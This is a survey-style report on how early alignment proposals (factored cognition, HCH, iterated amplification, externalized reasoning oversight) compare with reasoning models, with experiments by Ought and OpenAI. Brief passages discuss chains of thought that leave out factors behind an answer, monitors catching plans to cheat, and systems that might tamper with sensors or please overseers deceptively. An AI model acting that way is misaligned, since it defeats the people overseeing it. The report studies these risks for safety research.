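# Factored cognition, amplification and readable chains of thought: how far early alignment proposals foresaw reasoning models

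## Background: reasoning models, the early proposals and what counts as foreseeing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Between 2016 and 2022, several alignment researchers proposed systems that would do their hard thinking in steps a person could read, so that someone could spot bad reasoning before it led to a bad action. The main proposals are factored cognition, HCH, iterated amplification and externalized reasoning oversight. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and the strongest AI systems have worked this way ever since. Their developers did not follow the designs in the proposals. How much the proposals still foresaw depends on what each one described and on what a reasoning model is.

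### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes which token is likely to come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text, so it predicts each token from the user's question and everything it has written so far. People easily get this wrong, and a quiz for lay users in *PatchLens* (2026) includes, as one of its wrong answers, the idea that the model predicts each token from the question alone.

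Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this loop into one line. Let *S*₀ be the user's input, *M* the model, and ⊕ the joining of a token to the end of a text. Then:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Each run of *M* can do only a limited amount of work, and only the text passes from one run to the next. (Working systems store some intermediate numbers to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory goes blank every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board each time. Such a person would soon start writing down partial results.

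A chain of thought is the text a language model writes on the way to its answer. Users can elicit one with a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step". Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published on such prompts in 2021, and teams led by Jason Wei and Takeshi Kojima followed in 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. One model immediately answered that this was a sugar cube, then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The first model wrote its explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer.

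A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. They do this mainly by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward. Suppose someone asks one how to pack exactly 44 eggs into full boxes of ten and six. An invented chain of thought might run:

> I'll use as many tens as possible. Four tens make 40, which leaves 4 eggs, and no box holds 4. That doesn't work, so I'll go back and try three tens. They make 30, which leaves 14, but 14 isn't a multiple of 6. Two tens make 20, which leaves 24, and that is four sixes. To check, 20 + 24 = 44.

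The answer is then two boxes of ten and four of six. A language model can only go back by writing more, since the loop only adds to the end of the text. The failed start with four tens stays in the text and keeps the model from trying the same thing again. Real chains of thought do this at much greater length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes an excerpt from one. The model is solving an equation with nested square roots, squares both sides twice, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

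### The proposals, and the planner

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised person who answers questions with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in January 2016. Iterated amplification is a training scheme that repeatedly combines a person and many copies of a model into a stronger system, then trains a new model to imitate that system. The imitation step is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce quickly what a slower or larger system does. Factored cognition, the main project of the non-profit Ought in 2018, means solving a hard task by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. In August 2022, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, which means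 making a language model think in text and checking that text for unacceptable reasoning.

Much other writing on advanced AI starts from how a system chooses its actions, and its central term is consequentialism. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, says that a system reasons as a consequentialist when it takes an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. A traveller goes to the airport because she wants to be in Oxford, whatever she feels about airports. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does the same within one game. People do it across domains, as when someone wins a chess tournament for the prize money, uses the money to rent a car and drives to the shop for milk.

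In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that the consequences of an act decide whether it is right. This has little to do with the AI sense of the word. A strict Kantian rejects the ethical theory, but she is a consequentialist in the AI sense when she sets an alarm to catch a train. Arbital also describes a weaker case, pseudoconsequentialism. For example, a program that has learned the video game Pong may not predict where the ball will go, and may only repeat moves that won before. Neither definition specifies the medium, so a system could forecast in readable sentences or in numbers, as a chess program does.

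### Forecast, proposal, idealised model

Texts from 2018 about an AI that reasons in readable steps were often not forecasts, though after 2024 they can look like predictions that came true. A forecast states that something will happen. "By 2025 the leading systems will write thousands of words before they answer" would have been a forecast, and we could now check whether it was right.

A proposal is a claim that something would be safer, or otherwise better, if people built it. Later events do not settle such a claim as easily as they settle a prediction. The proposal may have been right even if every company built something else. If companies build something similar for their own reasons, its author may be as surprised as anyone, because people tend to propose what they think will not happen by itself. Ought, for example, offered factored cognition as an alternative to the dominant approach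 at the time, in which developers rewarded agents for success at a task and left their reasoning unobserved.

An idealised model is judged by a different standard. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise way of stating what a person would conclude on full reflection, with all the help they could use. It imagines an endless supply of copies of that person consulting one another. It would count against this definition if the copies reached a conclusion that a wise person would reject, but the impossibility of assembling them does not.

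One text can contain more than one of these. Christiano also defined buildable versions of HCH, in which a prediction algorithm or a market replaces the copies. These versions count as proposals. Proposals also rely on forecasts, for instance that a system of the recommended kind could remain competitive with other systems.

In this report, an anticipation is a public statement of a feature of reasoning models made before there was public evidence of that feature. Forecasts and proposals can both contain anticipations, but resembling reasoning models is not enough. The claim that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps would have been an anticipation in 2018, but by August 2022 it was a published result. This report credits each feature separately because an author can be early on one and late on another.

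### Five features

Five features are enough to compare every proposal with reasoning models: the medium of thought, its structure, the training signal, how much thinking longer helps, and whether people can read and trust the text.

Reasoning models think in ordinary language, at least for long stretches of thought. Every run also involves a great deal of arithmetic on internal numbers, which never appears as text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text still matters. Nearly all leading systems use the transformer, a network design that processes its input in layers. What the later layers compute can reach the earlier layers only through a written token. A short inference can therefore stay inside the network, but a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. This constraint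 comes from the design, and some researchers have already built models that do more of their reasoning in numbers.

Structure concerns who sees which parts of a problem. Reasoning can be a tree, in which separate workers each receive one sub-question and return an answer, or one long text, in which every new token depends on everything before it. Both break a problem into steps, but only the tree hides the rest of the problem from whoever solves a part. This is called context-hiding decomposition. In the egg example, a separate worker could easily answer "do 24 eggs fill boxes of six?" without knowing about the 44. Deciding to try two tens next is harder to hand over, because it depends on the two failed attempts before it.

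In training, process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps of the reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. A teacher marking the egg problem by outcome would look only at the last line, while one marking by process would point out that 14 is not a multiple of 6. Teams led by Jonathan Uesato in 2022 and Hunter Lightman in 2023 studied process supervision on mathematics, but DeepSeek trained the forerunner of its R1 model by rewarding correct answers in the required format, with no reward for the content of the reasoning.

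OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when it thought for longer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent. That comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of longer thought. A chart of o1 alone is better evidence that longer thought helps. Its accuracy on the exam rises smoothly with the computing used to answer, plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the computing. OpenAI also let o1 try each problem many times. A vote among 64 attempts raised the score to 83 percent, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent. These separate attempts are a little more like a crowd of workers, except that each one tackled the whole problem. Longer thought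 can also be wasted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions chains of thought that are irrelevant or merely repetitive.

The last feature has two parts, legibility and access. Legibility is how well a person can read and understand a chain of thought. DeepSeek's forerunner to R1 sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain, so for R1 the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Access is whether a person can see the chain at all. OpenAI showed o1 users a summary written by a model and kept the raw text to itself.

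Faithfulness is how far a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a perfectly legible chain of thought can be unfaithful. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where a rule gives each number from all the earlier ones. A program that writes them out one by one needs every number it has written to compute the next, but it never writes down the rule. If the program adds ten to each number it writes and subtracts ten from each number it reads, it works as well as before, but its output becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who takes those numbers at face value will be wrong about all of them.

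This is a thought experiment about what could happen. Levy and colleagues also review direct evidence, from studies in which models left out of their chains of thought factors that had affected their answers. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete but still think it worth monitoring, because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do, and because on hard enough tasks they need to write out their reasoning. The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, since a monitor can catch a plan to cheat from the part of the reasoning that reveals it, without the full record needed to explain exactly how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task the part revealing the plan could be missing from the text.

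### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Christiano describes HCH |
| May 2018 | Ought presents factored cognition, with iterated amplification as a way to automate it |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell publish on prompts that make a model reason in steps |
| November 2021 | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, announces the Visible Thoughts Project |
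| January 2022 | Wei's team publishes on chain-of-thought prompting |
| May 2022 | Kojima's team publishes on "Let's think step by step" |
| August 2022 | Lanham proposes externalized reasoning oversight |
| November 2022 | Uesato's team compares process and outcome supervision |
| May 2023 | Lightman's team publishes on process supervision in mathematics |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
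| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes *DeepSeek-R1* |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues call on developers to keep chains of thought open to monitoring |
| December 2025 | Levy and colleagues argue against reading the chain of thought as an explanation |

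## Factored cognition: dividing a question among workers who each see a small part

Ought wanted to know how much thinking people can do in small pieces when nobody sees more than one piece. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes at a computer can look up facts, do calculations and answer many questions, but if the question comes from a field of physics she has never heard of, she will run out of time before she understands it. She could do far more if, during those 15 minutes, she could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as she is and also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that she sees the answer immediately. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, there are 10,000 two levels down, and Ought asked which tasks would stay out of reach if this went on. With no limit on the number of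 copies, the scheme becomes Christiano's HCH.

Real workers are not copies of one another, but Ought kept the rule that each contribution should be small and "mostly context-free". It did so because a model needs recorded examples of deliberation to learn to imitate it, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could learn to imitate those short actions, and a system could then apply the model repeatedly. Christiano's iterated amplification depends on a step like this.

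The rule also kept the reasoning visible. A worker who starts fresh and stops after 15 minutes cannot build a private understanding of the problem over several days, so anything passed to the next worker has to be written down. Ought deliberately put people in much the same position as Levy and colleagues' forgetful person at the whiteboard.

### From a question to subquestions and back

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the mechanism up from simple parts. Write H for a human worker with 15 minutes, *x* for the task and *n* for the number of times the system may call on a worker. With one call, the system gives H the task and returns her answer. With more calls, workers can take turns. For three calls:

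*f*(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

In the method Ought calls iteration, the innermost worker goes first. She sees the task, the number of calls remaining (two) and an empty draft, "init". The next worker sees the task and her draft, and the last one returns the answer. Each can leave notes for a successor. A language model writes in a similar loop, but it adds a single token at each turn, while a worker adds 15 minutes of work.

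Ought worked more on recursion, in which H can ask other workers questions. Its example is the multiplication 351 × 5019. The top worker sees a workspace with the question and an empty space for notes. She writes the subquestion "What is 300 × 5019?" A second worker receives a workspace with only that subquestion, and can ask subquestions too. The answer, 1,505,700, then appears in the top worker's notes. She might then ask for 51 × 5019, which is 255,969, add the two numbers and reply 1,761,669. The second worker never learns what the product was for. To keep the tree finite, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a subquestion may use.

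This works as long as a question fits into a sentence, but a list of a million numbers does not, and no worker could read it in 15 minutes. For such cases Ought uses pointers, short labels that stand for material the worker has not seen. A worker might receive the question "What is #1 times #2?" She can open #1 to see the number, or pass the label on unopened. She might receive a book as its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Pointers also save work. If a worker chooses an action without opening a pointer, its contents did not affect her choice, so the system can store the choice and reuse it.

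A worker also combines the answers, but a real person who waits hours for the answers to her subquestions gets far more than 15 minutes to think. Ought preferred to bring in a new worker each time answers came back, who would use the notes in the workspace to learn what was going on.

Ought also worried that a large tree could fail even if every worker acted sensibly, because no worker sees the whole problem. It suggested a command that turns the entire tree into data, which new workers could inspect piece by piece. Ought conceded that this may be circular, because workers with little context would have to reason about a very large computation, and the system may lack that ability.

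### Experiments with people

Ought built a web app called Mosaic for experiments with trees of questions. Ought (2018) set up a simpler app, Relay, to see which strategies people would come up with if they weren't restricted to questions and answers. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers used Relay to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed over to a player who was new to the problem.

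The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, but the time varied widely, and 15 of the 40 ended after five or fewer players. The longest relay had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a wrong line of code that none of them found in their ten minutes.

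One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing all ten minutes to read it. Work on another problem went better because someone had written down that the group needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could program without understanding the puzzle. Players began to tag their notes so others could tell what to skip. Ought had not run a controlled comparison, so it concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced.

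By 2019 Ought had moved from dividing up a task to dividing up the checking of an expert's work. Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert on Ought's staff read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. Either way, the expert argued for the claim, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations," with subclaims, each backed by short quotations. A different expert added quotations against the claim.

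The judges had not read the review. Each saw a single step of the argument and estimated the probability that the claim was true if all the subclaims were, or that a subclaim was true given the quotations. At least four judges rated each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on these arguments and simpler versions of them.

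The judges could not tell true claims from false ones by reading the claim alone, and their median estimate was 50 percent for both. With the full arguments, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and 1 of the 25 false ones did. That made 69 percent of the verdicts correct, while rejecting every claim unread would have made 51 percent correct. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so this was a modest success by its own standard.

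But the result was fragile. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after it had seen the data. A step passed if the estimate from nearly the most sceptical judge was above 23 percent. When the rule instead required the median estimate to be above 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent, and four in ten of the claims that passed were false. A version with quotations directly under the main claim and no subclaims scored 65 percent, and Ought could not show that the layer of subclaims helped. Its experts had also picked claims that suited arguments of this size.

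Some of the mistakes came from hiding the context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", sound like descriptions of teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, but the clues were scattered through the review, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters. In another review, a long paragraph listed the heroine's small humiliations and left a good impression of the film, although no single sentence praised it. Ought hoped that larger trees would handle such cases but did not show this here. The judges also had the easier half of the work, because the people who wrote the arguments had read everything.

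### Language models as the workers

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) had already set out a plan to automate the participants' work step by step. By 2022, language models could do much of that work. That October, Ought (2022) released a tutorial called the *Factored Cognition Primer* and a software library called Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which is for writing programs that make many separate calls to a language model. ICE records each call's input and output, so a programmer can open the tree of calls afterwards and look at any step.

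*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) turns the thought experiment about copies into a few lines of code. The program has the model split a question into two to five subquestions, with the instruction to make them "stand alone". The model answers each in a separate call, then answers the original question with those answers as background. Asked directly how creatine, a food supplement, affects cognition, the model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. With one layer of subquestions, such as "What is creatine?" and "How does creatine affect cognition?", it answered that the evidence is mixed. With two layers, it answered that the evidence is inconclusive.

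This is a demonstration on one question. One drawback is that the program answers all the subquestions at the same time, so an early answer cannot influence what the model asks next. As exercises, Stuhlmüller and colleagues suggest choosing the subquestions one at a time, and showing the model the larger question that each subquestion is meant to help answer. Both changes would bring the program closer to a single running chain of thought.

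*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a task from Elicit, Ought's research assistant for scientific literature. The task is to find out whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing program picked the one paragraph that seemed most relevant and had a language model answer from it. It correctly identified whether a placebo was used in 71 percent of 48 test trials. All 14 mistakes were on trials that did use a placebo, where the program had failed to pick the paragraph that made this clear.

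The new program imitates how the researchers read a paper. Their example is a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. The program first splits the paper into paragraphs, then approaches the question in two ways. One starts from the trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments. The model compares two paragraphs at a time, choosing the one that better answers "What were the trial arms?", until the best few are clear. From these, it produces the list "Azithromycin, Placebo" in another call. In further calls, it describes each arm and answers yes when asked whether any looks like a placebo. In a last call, it answers that participants could tell which arm they were in, although the bottles were identical, so this half of the program returns "Unclear".

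The other half asks of each paragraph separately whether, going by that paragraph alone, the paper used a placebo. The answer is yes for a paragraph about identical bottles of placebo and unclear for others. Ordinary code, with no language model, then combines the answers. It returns no if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, and otherwise returns yes if at least one answer is yes. The whole program returns yes if one half found a placebo and the other did not contradict this. "Unclear" does not count as a contradiction, so the result for this trial is yes. To describe the placebo, the program ranks the paragraphs again and answers from the top-ranked ones. It finds that the placebo was the liquid that normally carries the drug, without the drug.

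In 98 percent of the test trials, the program was right about whether there was a placebo. The record of calls shows that the questions about arms contributed almost nothing to this. Whenever the model found a placebo arm, it also concluded that participants might know which arm they were in. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have discovered that. Reppert and colleagues also point out that if one call writes the reasoning and another answers from that reasoning alone, the reasoning certainly played a part in the answer. Nobody can verify this for a chain of thought within a single call.

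A crude program that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent, only four points below the new program's 98. Describing the placebo was harder. The new program did this correctly for 65 percent of 20 trials, compared with 25 percent for Elicit's old program and 10 percent for the word search. Reppert and colleagues also tried filling a single prompt with as much of the paper as would fit and asking the model to think step by step, which got 30 percent. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, and they attribute most of their gains to better use of long texts. Dividing the work may therefore have helped mainly because the models of 2022 could not fit a whole paper in one prompt.

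### Why Ought rejected end-to-end training

A developer could have trained a single model end to end to go straight from paper to answer. End-to-end training adjusts every part of a system at once to improve the final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues against this with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. One of MuZero's networks looks like a model of the game, because it takes a position and a move and produces the next state. But DeepMind trained all the networks together to earn reward, so that state need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a position. By the same logic, steps that are clear at first will lose their meaning once a developer optimises all of them for one overall score.

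Ought had two objections to depending on results. First, results on some important questions, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, arrive too late or never, so people can judge only the reasoning. Second, depending on results could be unsafe, because any score only approximates what people want, and a capable enough system will find ways to raise it that they would hate, such as tampering with the sensors that measure it. If people understand what each part of the system does and why, they may be able to prevent this. Ought expected most systems to end up somewhere between step-based and results-based. It thought things would probably go well if, by the time AI transformed the world, most systems were largely step-based, with small amounts of training on results.

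These are arguments about what people should build. Ought was unsure what companies would build, and wrote in April 2022 that it was "up in the air" which tasks would be solved in which way. It thought systems made of understandable steps were ahead for the moment, but noted that end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. DeepMind and OpenAI were also better equipped for training on results. By January 2023, Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools for supervising steps, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

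That is a forecast of a different approach from the one Ought proposed. But it does not describe reasoning models, because Ought expected that training on results would leave people without readable steps. DeepSeek trained the predecessor of R1 on results, and the model still reasoned at length in ordinary language.

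## HCH and iterated amplification: people consulting copies of themselves

Paul Christiano described the extreme case, with unlimited copies, more than two years before Ought presented its thought experiment. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of a piece from January 2016, he imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So when Hugh asks it a question, he is in effect asking a copy of himself.

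HCH is an exact standard because it depends only on how Hugh behaves in a short time with the machine beside him. Asking what he would say after proper reflection is vague, since it leaves open how long he thinks and with what help. Christiano considered HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

Readers of the post pointed out that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an endless line of Hughs, none of whom does any work. He has to answer what he can and divide what he can't. Suppose he wants to prove a conjecture and sees that it would follow from three smaller results. He gives each to a copy, and any copy who is stuck asks other copies for still smaller results, until one of them can prove a result directly and send back the proof. The branches don't communicate, so the tree may prove the same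 small result thousands of times.

Another reader pointed out that several different machines could fit the definition. For example, a machine could answer every question with the same statement, one so persuasive that Hugh always repeats it. That machine would predict Hugh correctly, so it would fit. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless the chain of questions ends somewhere, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

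Christiano defined buildable versions that rely on a prediction algorithm or a market, and another in which a reinforcement learner gives whatever answer a person, Hugh, would rate most highly after consulting the learner. His intuition was that the learner could probably be as capable in this arrangement as outside it, but that a prediction algorithm probably could not. He also thought that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to serve Hugh's interests.

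### Eighty-five workers

Suppose each worker in a small tree has 15 minutes and may ask four subquestions, and delegation goes three levels down. One worker receives the original question, four receive her subquestions, 16 receive theirs, and the 64 at the bottom have to answer without help. Together, the 85 workers have 1,275 minutes to think, or a little over 21 hours.

Very little of this thought is sequential. If every worker sends out her four subquestions together, the longest chain in which one thought builds on another passes through four people, one on each level, so it lasts an hour at most. With *b* subquestions per worker and *d* levels of delegation, the tree has

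(*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1)

workers, but the chain is only *d* + 1 workers long. A fourth level would add 256 workers and 64 hours of thought to the example, and 15 minutes to the chain.

A worker can lengthen the chain by asking her subquestions one at a time, so that each can depend on the last answer. In HCH, waiting for the answers uses none of her time, because her clock stops while the copies work. If every worker did this, all 21 hours of work could be done in sequence. But only short written answers would pass between the workers, and each would have at most 15 minutes to understand what she had received.

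A reasoning model that writes one text of the same total length keeps its failed attempts in view, as in the egg example. If it finds two thirds of the way through that it has misread the question, it can start again. A worker at the bottom of the tree who notices such a mistake can only report it in her answer and hope that the people above her pass it on. But the workers can do most of their work in parallel, and a reader can check any worker's page without reading the other 84.

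One reader asked Christiano how hard a problem a larger tree could solve if it had ten levels and each person had a day and ten queries. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion workers. Christiano guessed that the difficulty was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. They disagreed about whether the workers together can understand something that none of them has had time to learn.

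### A model that stands in for the tree

Nobody can employ a billion copies of one person, so Christiano needed a way to train a model that would give roughly the answers the tree would give. Iterated amplification does this one level at a time. Write H for the person and A for the model. Amplify(H, A) is H working with several copies of A, and Distil trains a new model to produce that combined system's answers on its own, quickly. Then

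A[*n*+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[*n*]))

In the example with four subquestions, A[0] learns to imitate what H can do alone in 15 minutes. H then takes harder questions, divides each among four copies of A[0] and combines their answers, which is the work of five people. A[1] learns to give those answers directly. In the next round, H uses four copies of A[1], so the system does the work of 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 people. The round after that does the work of 1 + 4 × 21 = 85, and A[3] learns to imitate this whole tree, although H only ever worked on its top level. These totals are the ideal case, since every imitation loses something.

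*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the scheme for tasks that no person can perform or judge. Its example is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask the copies about costs, about who would use each system and about what could go wrong, then weigh the answers. This weighing involves value judgements, which the model is supposed to learn as it becomes competent. The division of work need not be efficient, since the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only ten percent better than one.

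The tree serves only to produce training examples. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to work differently, and saw this as an advantage because considering a problem whole is often much more efficient than solving its parts separately. The finished model would therefore not have to show any steps, whereas reasoning models write out their steps every time someone uses them.

### What AlphaGo Zero had in common with it

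Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017) describes a working example of the loop in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program's network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. Those estimates guide a search through possible continuations, with 1,600 steps for each move. The search chooses better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, which improved the next search, and repeated the process. Christiano treats the search as amplification and the training as distillation.

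Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the figures for AlphaGo Zero. After 36 hours of training, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it could beat that version by 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could learn no more from its own search. On the Elo scale, where the best human players are in the low 3,000s, it reached 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Distillation had given the network a professional's skill without search, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

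Go, however, has rules that decide who has won, and these tie the training to actual wins and losses. A commenter on Christiano's post made this point, and he agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than iterated amplification in general. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the method behind AlphaGo Zero strengthens an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build one solely from the person's decisions about how to divide questions and combine answers.

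The 2017 post also contains the closest thing in these proposals to a reasoning model. Christiano named two ways to amplify a question-answering system. The system could break a question into pieces and answer each, or a model could update a "cognitive workspace" many times to "think longer". A language model that adds to its chain of thought and rereads it does something very similar to the second. The anticipation is slight, though, because the idea takes up one sentence and Christiano did not specify that the workspace would hold ordinary language.

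### Keeping the model aligned from round to round

Christiano hoped that each round would make the model more capable without changing what it was trying to do. His argument resembles a proof by induction. A[0] imitates a person who means well, so it should mean well too. When she works with several well-meaning helpers, she remains in charge, so the combined system should mean well. The next model only copies the system's answers, so it gains no new aim. If both steps hold in one round, they should hold in every round.

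He did not think this would be true of AlphaGo's kind of search. A powerful search for the best way to reach a simple real-world goal would find ways that nobody wanted. Thinking longer seemed more promising to him, because a model that already aims to be aligned might use the extra thought to become both smarter and better aligned.

Both halves of the argument drew objections. In a 2018 exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. Commenters on the AlphaGo post worried more about distillation. One of them thought that making this step safe was the hardest part of the scheme, because a model can match the overseer's answers on every training question and still behave differently on a new kind of question. A model distilled by reward may also look for ways to please the overseer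 that she would reject if she understood them.

Safety measures would also take time. In the same discussion, a commenter estimated how much longer OpenAI would take to build a highly capable system with a safe version of iterated amplification than with the fastest method. He gave a 3 percent chance that it would take at most 10 percent longer, a 30 percent chance of at most ten times as long, and a 60 percent chance of at most a hundred times as long. He had little evidence to go on, as did Christiano when he wrote in 2017 that the chance of the basic strategy eventually producing safe agents as good as any others was "perhaps as high as 50%".

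### Tests on algorithms and on novels

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after, say, 50 shuffles. One way is to find where the item is after 25 shuffles, then where 25 more would take it. Each 25 can be split again into 12, 12 and 1. Only a single shuffle can be looked up directly, so splitting the problem all the way down takes 50 look-ups. The other tasks included finding the shortest route between two points in a network.

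A hand-written program, rather than a person, divided the tasks, and a second model learned to imitate it so that the researchers could use the program less often. The main model began with tasks of size 8. Whenever it predicted at least 85 percent of its training answers correctly, the tasks became harder, up to size 64.

The model trained by iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples with answers. OpenAI stressed that the goal was to match direct training with less information.

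These results were encouraging because training remained stable, even though the helpers answered at random at first and the model's target kept changing as it improved. But the tasks could be divided perfectly, and the hand-written program was built to divide them. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the experiments could not show whether people can divide interesting real-world problems.

OpenAI's next large test used a messier task, summarising whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to do this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, and the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple algorithm cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, using its summaries of the preceding sections as context, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated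 this until it had a summary of the whole book.

The model learned from example summaries that people wrote and from their comparisons of pairs of its attempts. They judged each attempt against the text the model had been given at that point, so they never had to read the book. Training on judgements of whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. People gave separate feedback on every intermediate summary, which makes this an early case of process supervision. A reader could also trace a doubtful claim in the final summary through the tree to the passage it came from.

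For the main test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too but were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on only its first part, the opening sections and the summary that joins them.

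Some errors came from dividing the text into passages. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss a love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Ought had run into the same problem with Ebert's reviews.

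The project was not full iterated amplification. The algorithm always divided books in the same way, so the model never had to learn how to divide them, and Wu and colleagues did not distil the tree into a model that could summarise a book in one step. Distillation would have required a model that could read an entire book, and would have saved little computing because most of it was done at the bottom of the tree.

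Later developers returned to the tree structure for long documents. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that open a fresh context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) comes with a warning that whoever solves a step "never sees the global problem", so each question has to contain everything needed to answer it, which is almost exactly Ought's rule.

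*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a recursive version of GPT-5-mini beat the ordinary GPT-5 on difficult tests with long texts, at a lower cost per question. HCH relies on judgement improving as the tree gets deeper, but more levels did not always help. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce such results, a DeepSeek model with two levels of calls spent over 12 minutes on a question about how often a label occurred, then failed to give its answer in the required form. In other runs, the lower calls supplied physical constants from memory when they should have searched the text.

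### Long thought, then training to get there faster

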